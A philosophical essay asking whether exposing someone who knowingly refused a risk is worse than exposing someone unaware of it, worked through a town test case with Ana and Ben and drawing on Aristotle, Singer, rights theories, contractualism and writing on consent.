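# Unaware of a risk or objecting to it: whether the difference matters morally

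## What "non-voluntary" and "involuntary" mean

In ethics, risk imposition means acting so that someone else bears a chance of harm, whether or not the harm follows. A motorist imposes risk on pedestrians, and a chemical plant imposes it on its neighbours. Consent can make such an act permissible when it would otherwise wrong the person. People fail to consent for different reasons. Some know of the risk and refuse it, but somebody exposes them anyway. Others never hear of it, so they can neither accept nor refuse it. Whether one of these is morally worse than the other matters to anyone who creates risks for many people at once, including those who build and deploy artificial intelligence (AI).

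Suppose a firm runs a single test beside a town of 1,000 residents, and the test gives each resident a 1 in 10,000 chance of dying. The expected number of deaths is 1,000 × 1/10,000, or 0.1, which is an average over many imagined repetitions. In any one run, most likely nobody dies. If the residents' chances are independent, the probability of no deaths is 0.9999 to the power of 1,000, or about 90 per cent.

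The firm wrote to Ana, one of the residents, about the test and gave her the figure. She wrote back refusing, and the firm read her letter and went ahead. Ben lives next door and has not heard about the test. His chance of dying is the same as hers. Ana's risk is involuntary because she knows of it and refuses it, but the firm imposes it anyway. Ben's is non-voluntary because he did not know about it and so could not accept or refuse it. The firm may have hidden the test from him, or a letter may have gone astray. The example leaves this open, though the reason can change the verdict on the firm.

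If nobody dies from the test, Ana and Ben have borne a pure risk, one that never turns into harm and that Ben may never find out about. Almost everything people do imposes some risk on somebody, so a strict right against every unconsented risk would bring ordinary life to a halt. Philosophers call this the problem of paralysis. The Routledge Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Risk* (1998) puts the number of chemicals that threaten people day to day at more than 60,000. Nobody has agreed to each of them or could even list them all. The entry also names, as one of the main ethical questions about risk, when it is acceptable to impose a risk on society at all. The comparison between Ana and Ben concerns the narrower question of which way of going without the residents' consent is worse, assuming this test needed it.

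### Valid consent and valid refusal

According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Informed Consent*, a person consents to someone else's doing a particular thing to her, under a particular description. A resident who agrees to some noise on Tuesday has therefore not agreed to a small chance of death that day, even if the same machine causes both. Consent is valid only if the person has the capacity to decide, has the relevant information, and agrees voluntarily, free of other people's control. The entry deals with medicine, where the question is usually what a doctor may do to one patient's body. These conditions apply well enough to the town, but the patient's veto is harder to apply there, because a veto for Ana would also settle the matter for the other 999 residents.

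The issue in Ben's case is information. Writers on consent disagree about whether a person must understand what she agrees to or need only have a fair chance to understand it. Patients and research participants often misread statistics about risk even when the wording is plain, and a form that lists every serious risk can be too long for anyone to take in. Some philosophers therefore hold that a real opportunity to understand is enough. Ben's case doesn't meet even this lenient standard, because he had no such opportunity.

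There are three legal standards for how much a doctor must disclose: what the profession customarily mentions, what a reasonable patient would find pertinent, or what the particular patient would find pertinent given her own values. A reasonable patient would probably consider a 1 in 10,000 chance of death for no benefit to be pertinent, and given her refusal, Ana certainly would. Consent is usually thought to remain valid when a patient is unaware of side effects that nobody knows about yet because research into them is still at an early stage. Ben's ignorance is different because the firm has the figure and he does not.

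Consent also needs some outward sign, at least in medicine, though the sign can be slight. A patient who holds still while a nurse approaches with a syringe consents tacitly, because a convention gives her silence that meaning. Where no such convention exists, critics call "presumed consent" a fiction. A defender can reply that the phrase means the person would have consented had she been able to decide. Some writers use this hypothetical consent to justify acting without asking. In Ben's case, it would be a claim about the answer he would have given, not evidence that he gave one.

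A valid refusal requires much less than a valid acceptance. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes a competent adult who turns down a safe and beneficial operation because he has misunderstood a simple medical fact, and there is no time to correct him. An equally uninformed "yes" would not have been valid, but medical practice still forbids forcing the operation on him. Some philosophers disagree, and argue in somewhat similar cases that a choice based on such a mistake expresses a mere desire, which others may override. If the ordinary practice is right, Ana's letter counts even if she misread 1 in 10,000 as 1 in 100. So a resident can be in a position to refuse the test without being in a position to accept it.

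### How established usages draw the line

Outside this comparison the two words have no settled meaning, and Ben changes category from one literature to the next.

In *Nicomachean Ethics*, Aristotle asks when people deserve praise or blame for what they do, and when they deserve pardon or pity. He holds that an act is not voluntary if it is done under compulsion or by reason of ignorance. Compulsion means that the cause lies outside the person, who contributes nothing, as when a wind carries him off. An act done by reason of ignorance is involuntary only if it brings the person pain and repentance. If he did not know what he was doing but feels "not the least vexation" at it, he acted neither voluntarily nor involuntarily. Aristotle thinks such a person should have a separate name, and calls him a "not voluntary" agent.

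The ignorance has to concern the particular circumstances of the act. A man may not know whom he is attacking, as when Merope took her son for an enemy. He may think that a sharp spear has a button on its point, or give someone a drink to save him and kill him with it. Ignorance of what one ought to do is no excuse, and people blame a man for it. A drunk man acts in ignorance but not *by reason of* ignorance, because his drunkenness is the cause. Scholars still argue over how strict this account is. In *Aristotle on when Ignorance is an Excuse*, Grgić (2026) argues for a looser reading, on which ignorance can excuse many acts that are not genuinely involuntary, while granting that at first glance only an agent who has suffered bad luck seems to qualify.

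All of this is about the person who acts. In the town, it fits an engineer who starts the machine believing it harmless and is either horrified or unmoved when he learns the truth. Ben has not done anything, but the test can be adapted to him by asking how he would react to learning of the risk. His exposure was involuntary if the news would pain him, and merely non-voluntary if it would not. Ben would then belong in Ana's class only if he would mind.

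I would be wary of leaning on it, and

 the trouble is the timing. Regret comes after the event, and the outcome colours it. A Ben who learns ten years later that he came through a 1 in 10,000 chance may well shrug, though he would have refused beforehand, and a Ben whom the test kills regrets nothing. Aristotle himself, when he discusses acts under pressure, ties both words to the moment of action, which sits awkwardly with a test that waits for later feelings. What Ben would have answered in advance is a better guide.

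The same discussion of pressure also applies to residents who do agree. No captain would throw his cargo overboard in ordinary circumstances, but any sensible one would do it in a storm to save himself and his crew. Aristotle calls such acts mixed, but closer to voluntary. A resident who signs the firm's form because the firm employs half the town and threatens to leave is in a similar position. She acts voluntarily in Aristotle's sense, but her consent may still fail the modern requirement that it be free.

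The literature on euthanasia uses the same two terms but distinguishes them differently. In *Practical Ethics*, Peter Singer counts euthanasia as involuntary when the person is capable of consenting to her death but does not, either because nobody asks her or because she chooses to go on living. He uses "non-voluntary" for people who cannot understand the choice between life and death, such as severely disabled infants, or adults who have permanently lost the capacity and left no earlier request or refusal. By analogy, Ana's and Ben's cases would both be involuntary, and the only non-voluntary cases in town would be those of people like the baby across the road.

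Singer concedes that his definition "lumps two different cases under one heading". He sees a significant difference between killing someone who chooses to live and killing someone who has not consented but would have if asked. He does not discuss the person who was not asked and would have said no, whose case is most like Ana's. He also thinks the unasked case hardly arises in practice, since one can simply ask. That is fair at a bedside, but a firm with 1,000 neighbours has to spend time and money on asking, and may lose its test by doing so. People are therefore commonly exposed to risks without being asked.

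In everyday moral thinking, Singer treats people who refuse euthanasia the same as people who could consent but are not asked. He accepts euthanasia only for people who lack the ability to consent and for people who have made an informed, voluntary and settled decision to die, which excludes both groups. He allows that involuntary euthanasia might seem justifiable in a rare case at the critical level, the more reflective of two levels of moral reasoning he takes from the philosopher R. M. Hare.

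Other writers on euthanasia use narrower definitions. In the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Voluntary Euthanasia*, "involuntary" requires a competent person's explicit opposition, and "non-voluntary" covers people who are not competent, or cannot express a wish at the time, and have not expressed one before. Ana's counterpart fits the first definition. Ben's fits neither, because he is competent and could answer if anyone spoke to him. *Life and Death with Liberty and Justice*, a book on the euthanasia debate, also considers the killer's assumptions. It classes killing an incompetent patient as nonvoluntary if the killer assumes that she would consent, and involuntary if he assumes that she would not. It also classes killing a competent patient who has not consented as involuntary, because involuntary killing contains an element of imposition, in that the killer either does not consult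 the patient's judgement, which is rather like Ben's case, or overrides it, which is rather like Ana's.

Sociologists of risk start from the decision. In *Risk: A Sociological Theory*, Niklas Luhmann conceives of risk as the possibility that a decision attributable to a decision-maker will trigger unexpected, unlikely and harmful consequences. As Iguchi summarises him in *Risk Sociology and the Fukushima Nuclear Disaster*, Luhmann contrasts risk with danger, which people attribute to something outside themselves, whether nature, God, demons or other individuals. The same test is then a risk for the firm that decides to run it and a danger for its neighbours, whether or not they have objected.

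Paaßen, Alpsancar and colleagues (2025), in *Healthy distrust in AI systems*, apply this to AI. A practitioner who uses an AI system takes a risk, while the people affected by its decisions face a danger that they can hardly avoid. They also separate two conditions for taking a risk, knowing about it and deciding to take it, using the example of a sixteenth-century sailor crossing the Atlantic. If he has never heard of pirates, he cannot take the risk of capture. If he is a slave forced to sail, he does not take it either, because the decision was not his. The knowledge condition seems to be their own addition, since Luhmann's definition requires only that the loss can be traced to a decision, and it covers unexpected consequences.

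The ignorant sailor and the slave closely resemble Ben and Ana, but not exactly. The sailor chose to sail, whereas Ben neither knew about the risk nor decided to take it. Ana knew about the risk but did not decide to take it. She also put her refusal on record, which may count against the firm more than anything Ben lacked, so his case is not necessarily worse than hers.

Being unaware of a risk is also different from the risk itself being hidden. One classification of unacceptable risks separates involuntary risks from hidden ones. Involuntary risks are beyond a person's control, and someone has assumed or neglected her consent to them. Hidden risks are those whose nature a person cannot see or comprehend without intuition or special training. Ana and Ben do not fit neatly under these two headings. If the test releases something invisible, neither Ana nor Ben can sense the risk, and Ana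 knows of it only because the firm told her.

### The states a person can be in

Much of the disagreement over words comes from conflating whether a person can choose, what she knows, and what she has answered or would answer if asked. Separating these gives seven states.

| State | Example in the town | What she knows | Her answer | Kind of risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Consenting | A resident who reads the figure and freely signs | The risk and its size | Yes | Voluntary, if the consent is valid |
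| Knowing and objecting | Ana | The risk and its size | No | Involuntary |
| Knowing silence | A resident who reads the letter and puts it in a drawer | The risk and its size | None | Neither term fits |
| Half-aware or disbelieving | A resident who has heard a rumour, or thinks the letter is a hoax | Part of it, or she does not believe it | Usually none | Borderline |
| Unaware, would accept | Ben, if he would have said yes | Nothing | None, but would be yes | Non-voluntary |
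| Unaware, would refuse | Ben, if he would have said no | Nothing | None, but would be no | Non-voluntary |
| Incapable | A baby, or an unconscious patient | Nothing she could use to decide | None possible | Non-voluntary, but a separate problem |

Ben appears twice because we don't yet know from the story what he would have said. Singer's "non-voluntary" covers only the bottom row, so his remarks on non-voluntary euthanasia do not apply to Ben. Like Ben, the incapable person had no chance to accept or refuse. But the firm could have given Ben that chance by sending him a letter, which would not have helped the baby. In medicine, rules about proxies and advance directives cover people who cannot be given that chance.

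The resident with the letter in her drawer may not mind the test, or she may be afraid of her employer or think that objecting is useless. Her silence counts as consent only if a convention, such as a published deadline for objections, makes it so and she knows about it. Otherwise she has neither accepted nor refused, and it would be as wrong to treat her as a volunteer as to treat her as an objector.

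Half-awareness comes in degrees and has no sharp border with Ben's rows. A resident who has heard that the test is "not entirely safe" knows something, though perhaps not enough to give valid consent. The resident who thinks the letter is a hoax has had her opportunity but does not believe what she read. If she replies that she sees no danger but wants no part in the test, she has refused, and on the ordinary medical view her refusal stands despite her mistake.

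A standing objection is harder to classify. Ben may have told everyone for years that no firm should put him at risk without asking. He is still unaware of this test, so he has not refused it specifically. But the firm has good evidence of what he would say, and if it has heard him say so, it can hardly claim that it had to guess. The grid describes the exposed person, so the firm's knowledge has to be specified separately. The firm learned of Ana's refusal from her letter. If the letter had been lost in the post, Ana would still be in the same row, but the firm would not know that she objected.

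The question about Ana and Ben compares the second row with either the fifth or the sixth, and the choice matters a good deal. If Ben would have accepted, as in the fifth row, he and Ana differ in what they want as well as in what they know, and a judgement that Ana's case is worse may rest entirely on the difference in what they want. Singer draws this contrast. The sixth row is a better comparison because both residents are against the test and the firm acts against the will of each. Ana still differs from Ben in two ways, since she knows of the risk and has said no. The silent resident in the third row knows of the risk, as Ana does, but has given no answer, like Ben, so comparing her with them helps to show which of these two differences matters morally.

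## Cases that differ only in what the person knows, and the argument for equal weight

Philosophers often test whether a feature of an act matters morally by imagining a pair of cases that differ only in that feature. If the cases seem equally bad, they infer that the feature has no moral weight of its own. If one seems worse, they attribute the difference to the feature.

James Rachels gave the best-known example in 1975, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Doing vs. Allowing Harm* retells it. One man drowns his young cousin in the bathtub. Another man plans to do the same, but finds his own cousin already unconscious under the water and leaves him there. Rachels invites readers to agree that the drowner behaves no worse than the man who stands by. He concludes that killing is in itself no worse than letting die, so if typical killings are worse, other factors must explain why.

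Critics have raised two objections to this argument. Scott Hill denies that the cases match, because the man who stood by could have killed the boy instead, whereas the drowner never had the option of merely letting him die. Frances Kamm doubts that the two men acted equally badly. She suggests asking what other people may do to each man if it would bring the child back to life, and she thinks they may kill the drowner but not the man who stood by. In cases about risk, it is also useful to check whether both people had the same options and what others may do to each of them.

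### Roulette on a sleeper and on someone awake

Smith, in *Probability, Normalcy and the Right against Risk Imposition*, describes a man, A, who puts one bullet in a revolver, spins the cylinder, aims at B's head and pulls the trigger. The chamber is empty, and B is asleep and feels no fear. If the revolver has six chambers, B faced a one in six chance of death. Smith assumes everyone agrees that A acts wrongly, and argues that the act also looks like a violation of B's rights. No amount of pleasure could justify it. B or a bystander could have used even extreme force to stop A, and the state could punish him if he had no strong reason or excuse.

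Bowen (2022), in *‘But You Could Have Hurt Me!’*, uses a similar case in which a woman plays roulette once on her sleeping housemate. If the woman confesses in the morning, the housemate may become distressed, buy a lock for her door or move out. Bowen leaves these harms aside because they come after the risk and might never happen.

Now suppose B is awake. He sees the revolver and says no, but A pulls the trigger anyway, and again the chamber is empty. Everything Smith lists still applies. A version of Kamm's check gives the same result. If a bystander can stop A only by shooting him, she may shoot whether B is asleep or protesting. It would be strange to ask her to hold back because B hasn't noticed the danger.

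The two cases also differ in other ways, though. The waking B is terrified, and his fear is a harm in addition to the one in six risk. He might also duck or grab the gun. Hill's complaint applies too, because A could have woken the sleeping B and asked him, while the waking B has already given his answer. The sleeping B is also more like an unconscious patient than like Ben, who could have answered a letter at any time. The roulette cases do establish that a victim's ignorance is no excuse for exposing him to a risk, but they are much less useful for deciding whether overruling him would have been worse.

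### Ana and Ben with the other differences removed

We can match the cases more closely in the town example. Suppose the firm writes to both Ana and Ben on the morning of the test, but only Ana's letter arrives. The test that evening will reach every room in town, and nobody can leave in time, so neither of them can change their 1 in 10,000 chance of death. Ana isn't afraid of so small a risk, but she doesn't want to bear it for the firm's benefit, so she writes back to refuse. Ben would have refused too if his letter had arrived. The firm has hidden nothing. It runs the test, as it would have whatever either of them replied, and nobody dies.

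The case gives the firm a fixed intention to go ahead so that it is equally ready to override Ana and Ben. Without that intention, the firm might seem more brazen towards Ana, since it defies her but merely fails to reach Ben.

The two residents still differ in three ways. Ana knows something about her evening that Ben does not, she has made up her mind and said so, and the firm has her letter when it starts the machine. On the equal-weight position, these facts make no important difference to how badly the firm treats each of them. People can reach this position from quite different moral theories, and some of their reasons are better than others.

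### Counting expected harm

The simplest argument for equal weight is arithmetic. Someone who judges acts by their expected results multiplies each possible harm by its probability, adds up the products and compares the total with the expected benefits. The test adds 1/10,000 of a death for Ana and the same for Ben. Her letter changes neither the probability of death nor how bad it would be. Any fear she felt would count as a separate harm, but the case excludes fear. The firm therefore treats her exactly as badly as it treats Ben.

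This argument makes too many cases equivalent. A resident who read the figure and freely signed also bears a 1 in 10,000 risk, so by the same arithmetic the firm treats her no better than it treats Ana. Consent would then matter only for its side effects, such as keeping people calm.

One repair counts frustrated desires as harms. Bowen examines it using the desire theory of wellbeing, on which a person's life goes well to the extent that she gets what she wants. The sleeping housemate wants not to be at risk, so the roulette makes her life go worse even if she never finds out. Bowen takes her "actual" desires to include roughly what she would want if someone asked her, so Ben counts as having this desire too. Ana and Ben then both lose something that the resident who signed does not. But Bowen rejects this as the explanation of why risk matters. He argues that risk is either never harmful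 in itself or harmful in only a small range of cases, so its harmfulness cannot explain why it matters in the other cases.

Even with the repair, the premise that only expected results count faces a problem. Smith imagines a low-risk version of roulette, in which A picks at random from 100,000 revolvers, only one of which holds a bullet. With six chambers each, B's chance of death is 1 in 600,000. More revolvers would bring it below the chance that A's toaster starts a fire and kills B next door, which Smith puts at one in billions. If A enjoys the game as much as he enjoys toast, the expected results then favour the game, if anything. Yet B would be justified in using force to stop A from playing, but plainly not to stop him from making toast.

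Smith changes A's aim to test whether the two cases differ because A intends the risk when he plays roulette and merely foresees it when he makes toast. In the new case, A's toaster is broken, and someone offers to make him toast if he plays low-risk roulette on B. A now wants only toast, but Smith thinks he acts hardly any better than before. If Smith is right, people's judgements of the roulette case depend on something other than the size of the risk, the size of the benefit or A's aim. Something else might then separate Ana from Ben too, and a calculation that leaves out this factor cannot show that it has no weight.

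Someone who judges acts by their expected results can reply that people react to the roulette because a man who would play it is dangerous in other ways. That may well explain part of the reaction. But this explanation depends on A's character and future conduct, and Bowen tried to exclude it by specifying that the shooter never plays again.

### A right that neither of them has waived

Theories of rights explain more easily why consent matters. *Risk and Rights* (Steigleder 2012) starts from a toxin that makes 25 per cent of exposed adults severely ill, though nobody can tell in advance which ones. Each adult has a right that other people not harm her health. Since any of them could fall ill, exposing her to the toxin might infringe this right. Considered from her side alone, the right not to be harmed therefore implies a right not to be put at risk.

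Steigleder then limits the right. To avoid the problem of paralysis, he allows people to impose risks when they have sufficient reasons. He sorts risks by the effects of generally permitting or prohibiting them. If generally permitting a risk would do too much damage to the wellbeing of those exposed, imposing it needs special justification. If generally prohibiting it would take away too much of people's freedom to act, they may impose it. This classification does not depend on whether the exposed person has noticed the risk.

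He also asks whether the right covers a danger that turns out not to have been real. Two men find a pistol on a table, and neither knows whether it is loaded. On a whim, one aims at the other and pulls the trigger. The magazine is empty, so the pistol could not have fired. The man still should not have pulled the trigger, because a reasonable person had to assume that the pistol might be loaded. Steigleder adds, in brackets, that this holds even if the other man does not know what is happening.

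On Steigleder's account, the risk depends on what a reasonable person would have to assume about the act, not on what the potential victim knows. Steigleder finds it inadequate to say that a risk infringes rights by frightening people, because many exposed people never learn of the risk, and others learn of it and stay calm. The argument for equal weight adds the ordinary view that a competent adult can waive a right of this kind only by consenting. Neither Ana nor Ben has consented, so if the firm lacks sufficient reasons, it violates the same right in both.

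Much of this debate stems from the work of Judith Jarvis Thomson. According to Bowen, she saw the appeal of a right against risk but concluded in *The Realm of Rights* (1990) that people do not have one. On her view, too, Ana and Ben are equal with respect to rights against risk, since neither has any.

The same is true if the right begins only above some level of risk. With the threshold at 1 in 5,000, neither Ana nor Ben has a claim against the firm, and at 1 in 50,000 both do. Thresholds have a well-known defect, which Smith illustrates with an example from David McCarthy. A landowner can secretly dump a chemical either in a pond he shares with one neighbour, who then has a 1 in 1,000 chance of exposure to a harmful quantity, or in a river with a million people downstream, who each have a 1 in 1,000,000 chance. If the threshold lies between these figures, only using the pond infringes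 anybody's rights, although using the river gives a chance of about 63 per cent that at least one person is exposed to a harmful quantity. This defect concerns how risks add up across a group. The landowner acts secretly in both cases, and the ignorance of the people at risk doesn't weaken their claims in either.

McCarthy avoids the defect by holding that every imposed risk, however small, infringes a right. To keep ordinary life possible, he allows an infringement when the reasons for it sufficiently outweigh the burden on the right-holder. Smith replies that this gives rights little weight, because a wish for toast would be enough to outweigh one.

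Whether McCarthy's formula treats Ana and Ben alike depends on what counts as a "burden". If the burden is only the chance of death, theirs are equal. If it also includes being overruled, Ana's is heavier, and the argument from rights does not rule this out. Steigleder's formula leaves the same gap. Even if two people hold the same right, a reason good enough to expose someone whose letter went astray might not be good enough to expose someone who wrote back and refused.

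Some work on rights lends some support to giving the two cases equal weight. Bowen notes that many theories measure how stringent a right is by the harm its holder would suffer if others ignored it, which is why a right against torture is stronger than a right against a slap. For both residents, that harm is death. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Warren Quinn holds that blame for violating a right depends mostly on motive and expected harm. The police need less justification than other citizens to enter a home, yet he thinks an unjustified break-in by the police is, if anything, worse. The firm's motive and the expected harm are the same for Ana and Ben, so on Quinn's measure the firm deserves about the same blame for both. But a measure drawn from break-ins may not capture everything wrong with ignoring a refusal.

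### Options that disappear unnoticed

The legal philosopher John Oberdiek explains differently how a risk can wrong someone who never finds out about it. In *The Moral Significance of Risking* (2012), he draws on Joseph Raz's idea that people exercise autonomy by choosing, and so need a variety of options. Oberdiek compares imposing a risk on someone to laying traps around her. She can still move, but some of the steps open to her are no longer safe, whether or not she sees the traps. Steigleder reports another of his examples, in which every red car of a certain model explodes in use and no blue one does. The fault removes the red car from a buyer's acceptable choices even if she has never heard of it.

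The argument also requires that people's interest in keeping their safe options be strong enough to put others under a duty. If it is, an imposed risk can breach that duty even when it never turns into harm. A review of the article on the law site Jotwell quotes Oberdiek as saying that such a risk may leave a victim's "experiential or biological life" untouched and still affect her "normative life". Rowe, in *Can a risk of harm itself be a harm*, explains that Oberdiek assesses risk by the evidence a reasonable person would use. By that test, Ben's ignorance does not reduce his risk, and every way of spending the evening in town is slightly less safe for him as much as for Ana.

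The reviewer on Jotwell objects that saying a risk "limits" options is partly a metaphor. In some cases of pure risk, the victim has as many choices as before, and a bad outcome is only more likely. Ben can still cook, read or go to bed. Each now carries an extra 1 in 10,000 chance of death, but he has not lost any of them the way a man loses a path with a trap on it.

Steigleder makes a related point with his toxin example. If the toxin harms only people with a certain trait, it is hard to say which safe option someone without the trait has lost. One can answer that, for all anyone knows, she might have the trait, but then her interest in avoiding harm explains what is wrong without a separate interest in having options. He also gives the example of workers who dig holes in a pavement that he uses every day. The holes leave him fewer routes, but he has no serious complaint as long as he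 can see them and get past safely.

These objections are strong against the claim that a right against risk is based on lost options. The argument for equal weight also depends on the claim that losing options unknowingly reduces a person's autonomy as much as losing them knowingly. A pedestrian who sees the hole chooses among the remaining routes, while one who doesn't see it thinks he has a choice that he lacks. The evening test leaves nobody a safe route, so Ana and Ben don't differ in this way.

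### Principles that people could reject

In *What We Owe to Each Other* (1998), T. M. Scanlon defends contractualism, the view that, roughly, an act is wrong if people could reasonably reject any principle allowing it. Whether they could depends on the reasons that someone in a given position would have for rejecting the principle, even if nobody voices them.

Suppose the firm acts on the principle that a company may expose its neighbours to a 1 in 10,000 chance of death for its own profit. Anyone in the path of the test has a reason to reject this principle, because it exposes them to a chance of dying for no benefit. Ana would have this reason even if she had never written her letter. Ben has it too, though he doesn't know that it applies to him tonight. If people could reasonably reject the principle, the firm wrongs both Ana and Ben, and on the same ground.

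Contractualists disagree about how to weigh reasons that involve chances. Endörfer (2025), in *Contractualism and Compensation for Risk Impositions*, describes two camps that have emerged over the past two decades. *Ex ante* contractualists look at people's prospects before anyone knows the outcome. On this approach, which Johann Frick defends in *Contractualism and Social Risk* (2015), each resident's complaint reflects a 1 in 10,000 chance of death. *Ex post* contractualists consider the complaint of whoever dies. Some, such as Suikkanen (2019) in *Ex ante and ex post contractualism*, have tried to combine the two approaches. According to Endörfer, what people owe to the victims of risky but socially beneficial activities depends directly on which version they adopt.

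The choice makes little difference to Ana and Ben. Before the test, they have the same chance of dying. If it kills one of them, a life is lost whichever of them it is, and if it kills neither, neither has a complaint about dying.

The wording of the principle matters more. Ana could say that the firm acted on a narrower principle, that a company may expose neighbours *who have told it not to*. She may have an extra reason to reject this principle, because it lets others read her refusal and carry on. Scanlon gives weight to people's reasons for wanting what happens to them to depend on their own choices. A defender of equal weight can answer that Ben has those reasons too. He lost his say when the letter went astray, though the firm would have ignored any objection from him, as it ignored Ana's. On this reply, neither resident had any control over the test, and Ana's letter only made her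 lack of control obvious.

This reply is good if the point of refusing is to affect what happens. But if a refusal also places a special demand on the firm, Ana still has the stronger complaint.

### Why equality in one pair may not carry over

Even if the firm treats Ana and Ben equally badly that evening, what people know may still matter in other cases. Kagan (1988), in *The additive fallacy*, objects to generalising from a single pair of cases. People who do so assume that if a factor matters at all, it makes a difference in every pair that differs only in that factor. Kagan traces this to an assumption that an act's moral status is a sum to which each factor contributes separately. If that were so, a factor that adds nothing in one pair would add nothing in any other.

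He asks why the factors should add up, when they might multiply or combine in some other way. He also points out that one could describe another pair, matched as well as Rachels's, in which the killing seems far worse than the letting die. If the inference were valid, the two pairs together would prove that killing both is and is not worse in itself than letting die. Kamm holds a similar view, that a property can have different effects in different contexts.

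A formula shows how this could work for risk. Let *r* be the chance of harm. Let *u* be 1 if the person is unaware of the risk and 0 if she knows of it, and let *a* run from 0 to 1 according to how far knowing would have let her avoid it. Suppose that the wrong done to her is *r*(1 + *k* × *a* × *u*), where *k* is a positive number. When neither Ana nor Ben can avoid the risk, *a* is 0 and the wrong done to each is *r*. When knowing would have let Ben avoid it completely, *a* is 1 and the wrong done to Ben is *r*(1 + *k*), while the wrong done to Ana is still *r*. If the formula were right, the unavoidable case alone would not show that awareness has no weight. The formula is only an illustration, and nobody has a value for *k*.

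One can accept Kagan's point and still hold that values add. Brown (2020), in *The Significance of Value Additivity*, argues that the fault lies in a careless version of additivity, on which the value of two facts together is always the sum of their separate values. Applied to a single fact counted with itself, this gives *v*(X) = 2*v*(X), so every fact would have a value of zero. The careless version counts the overlap between facts twice. Brown corrects this by adding to the value of X only the value of the part of "X and Y" that does not overlap with X. The corrected rule allows a factor's effect to reverse, as in a view he takes from Kant, that happiness makes things better when the person is virtuous and worse when she is vicious.

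One change to the town example can show the effect of context. Suppose that a free bus leaves an hour before the test, and that everyone on it will be safe. If Ana takes it, her chance of death falls to zero while Ben's stays at 1 in 10,000. Comparing them in that case does not isolate the effect of context, because anyone who counts expected harm will already say that Ben, who faces the greater risk, is worse off.

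Suppose that Ana knows about the bus but stays, because she thinks she shouldn't have to leave her own kitchen for the firm's convenience. She and Ben again face the same risk, the firm would have gone ahead whatever they said, and nobody dies. Ben would have taken the bus if he had known. He can now complain that he lost a chance to protect himself, which he couldn't do when there was no way out. Ana had that chance and turned it down. It seems plausible that this strengthens Ben's complaint relative to Ana's, even though the risk to each of them is the same as before.

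How far it moves is less clear, since Ana can reply that the firm made her choose between leaving home and risking her life, and that it had no right to impose either. Someone who holds the equal-weight position might also say that the bus matters, and that knowledge matters only as a way to reach it. That preserves the claim that knowledge has no weight in itself, but it doesn't help the firm much. A resident who hasn't heard of the test has no reason to board the bus, so informing people and letting them protect themselves are in practice the same here.

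Kagan's objection applies equally to people who think Ana's case is worse. Even if her refusal seems to add something when she cannot escape, it may add less or more when there is a bus outside her door, so each setting needs its own comparison.

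## Reasons to think that overriding a known objection is worse

Many people will feel that Ana's letter must make a moral difference, even though it did not change her chance of death. But it is hard to say what the extra wrong is without naming something that Ben also lost.

### Saying no as an exercise of authority

An adult has authority over parts of her own life, above all her body and her home, and she uses it by agreeing and refusing. Dougherty's *Fickle Consent* gives two cases that show how much force a refusal can have. Alfred has wanted an earring for a long time and asks an acquaintance to pierce his ear, but on the day he loses his nerve and calls it off. He always loses his nerve beforehand and regains it afterwards, so the acquaintance knows that Alfred will later say the piercing would have been fine. Bethany told someone last week that he could take a shortcut across her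 lawn today. Yesterday she wrongly came to believe that he had stolen her garden gnome, and she withdrew the offer. He can prove who the real thief is, so he knows that she too will approve in the end.

It would still be wrong to pierce the ear or cross the lawn. Dougherty's principle is that, outside binding contracts, people must respect someone's present refusal even if she agreed in the past or will agree in the future. Weightier considerations can override this duty, so a man running from a violent mob may cross the lawn. The refusal must also be "well-formed", meaning that she is in a fit state of mind when she makes it. A refusal can be well-formed even if she has her facts wrong, as Bethany does about the gnome.

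If Dougherty is right, the firm cannot excuse itself by predicting that Ana will change her mind, even if it has years of data showing that people who object to such tests later stop minding them. That prediction gives the firm no more permission than Alfred's predictable regrets give the man with the needle.

People disagree about when outside influence makes a refusal ill-formed. Dougherty discusses a case from Andy Egan in which the sirens change what Odysseus wants without driving him mad, so that he calmly prefers to stay and listen. He had told his sailors to keep him tied to the mast, and now he asks them to let him go. Dougherty thinks the sailors would be kidnapping him if they refused. In a show of hands at a conference, 27 people thought the sailors could permissibly keep him tied up and 10 thought they could not. A firm facing an organised campaign might find some support here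 for discounting letters from people whose wishes the campaign had changed. It could not discount Ana's reply on that ground, because she read one letter and answered it the same day.

None of this yet shows that Ana was treated worse than Ben. When Alfred changed his mind, he took back a permission he had given. After that, the other man had no more right to pierce Alfred's ear than to pierce a stranger's. Ben is in the stranger's position, because he never gave the firm permission.

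Healey (2018), in *Consent, Rights, and Reasons for Action*, gives a more exact account, in which people owe one another duties, such as the duty not to cut someone's hair, and valid consent cancels a duty of this kind. Anyone who acts without consent wrongs the person to whom he owed the duty, and that person has a special standing to complain. A refusal leaves the duty as it was, so this account, like the argument from rights, does not distinguish Ana's case from Ben's.

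Someone who thinks that the firm treated Ana worse must therefore identify a further duty that it breached only in her case. Healey's view allows for this, because one person can owe another several independent duties not to do the same thing. He imagines a patient who consents to either of two operations. If the surgeon performs the one she believes is much worse for him, she has his consent but still wrongs him, because she also owed him a duty of care. Similarly, besides its duty not to endanger people, the firm might have a duty to comply with their decisions on matters that are theirs to decide. Ana had made such a decision and Ben had not, so the firm would have breached this duty only in her case.

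Ana is the only one whose decision the firm actually ignored, though a critic will point out that, in the matched case, it would have ignored Ben too. That readiness to ignore everybody counts against the firm's character equally in both cases, but it doesn't give Ben the complaint that Ana has. Similarly, a man who would break any promise he made may have as bad a character as a man who has broken ten, but if he has never made a promise, nobody can complain that he broke his word to them.

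One can reply that Ben was competent and could have answered a letter, so the firm owed him something extra too, a chance to decide. It gave Ana that chance, if only for show. If the firm never wrote to Ben, each resident has a complaint that the other lacks, and it is not obvious whose is stronger. If it did write but the letter never arrived, Ben's extra complaint largely disappears and Ana's remains. So the argument from authority seems to give Ana the stronger complaint in the matched case, where the firm tried to tell them both.

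Taylor argues in *Informed Consent, Autonomy, False Beliefs, and Ignorance* that neither ignorance nor false belief compromises a person's autonomy with respect to her decisions. On that view, Ben's decision to spend the evening at home would be fully his own, whereas the firm overrode a decision of Ana's. This does not settle whether Ana has the stronger complaint, because Taylor's claim concerns decisions that people make, and Ben's complaint is about one he never got to make.

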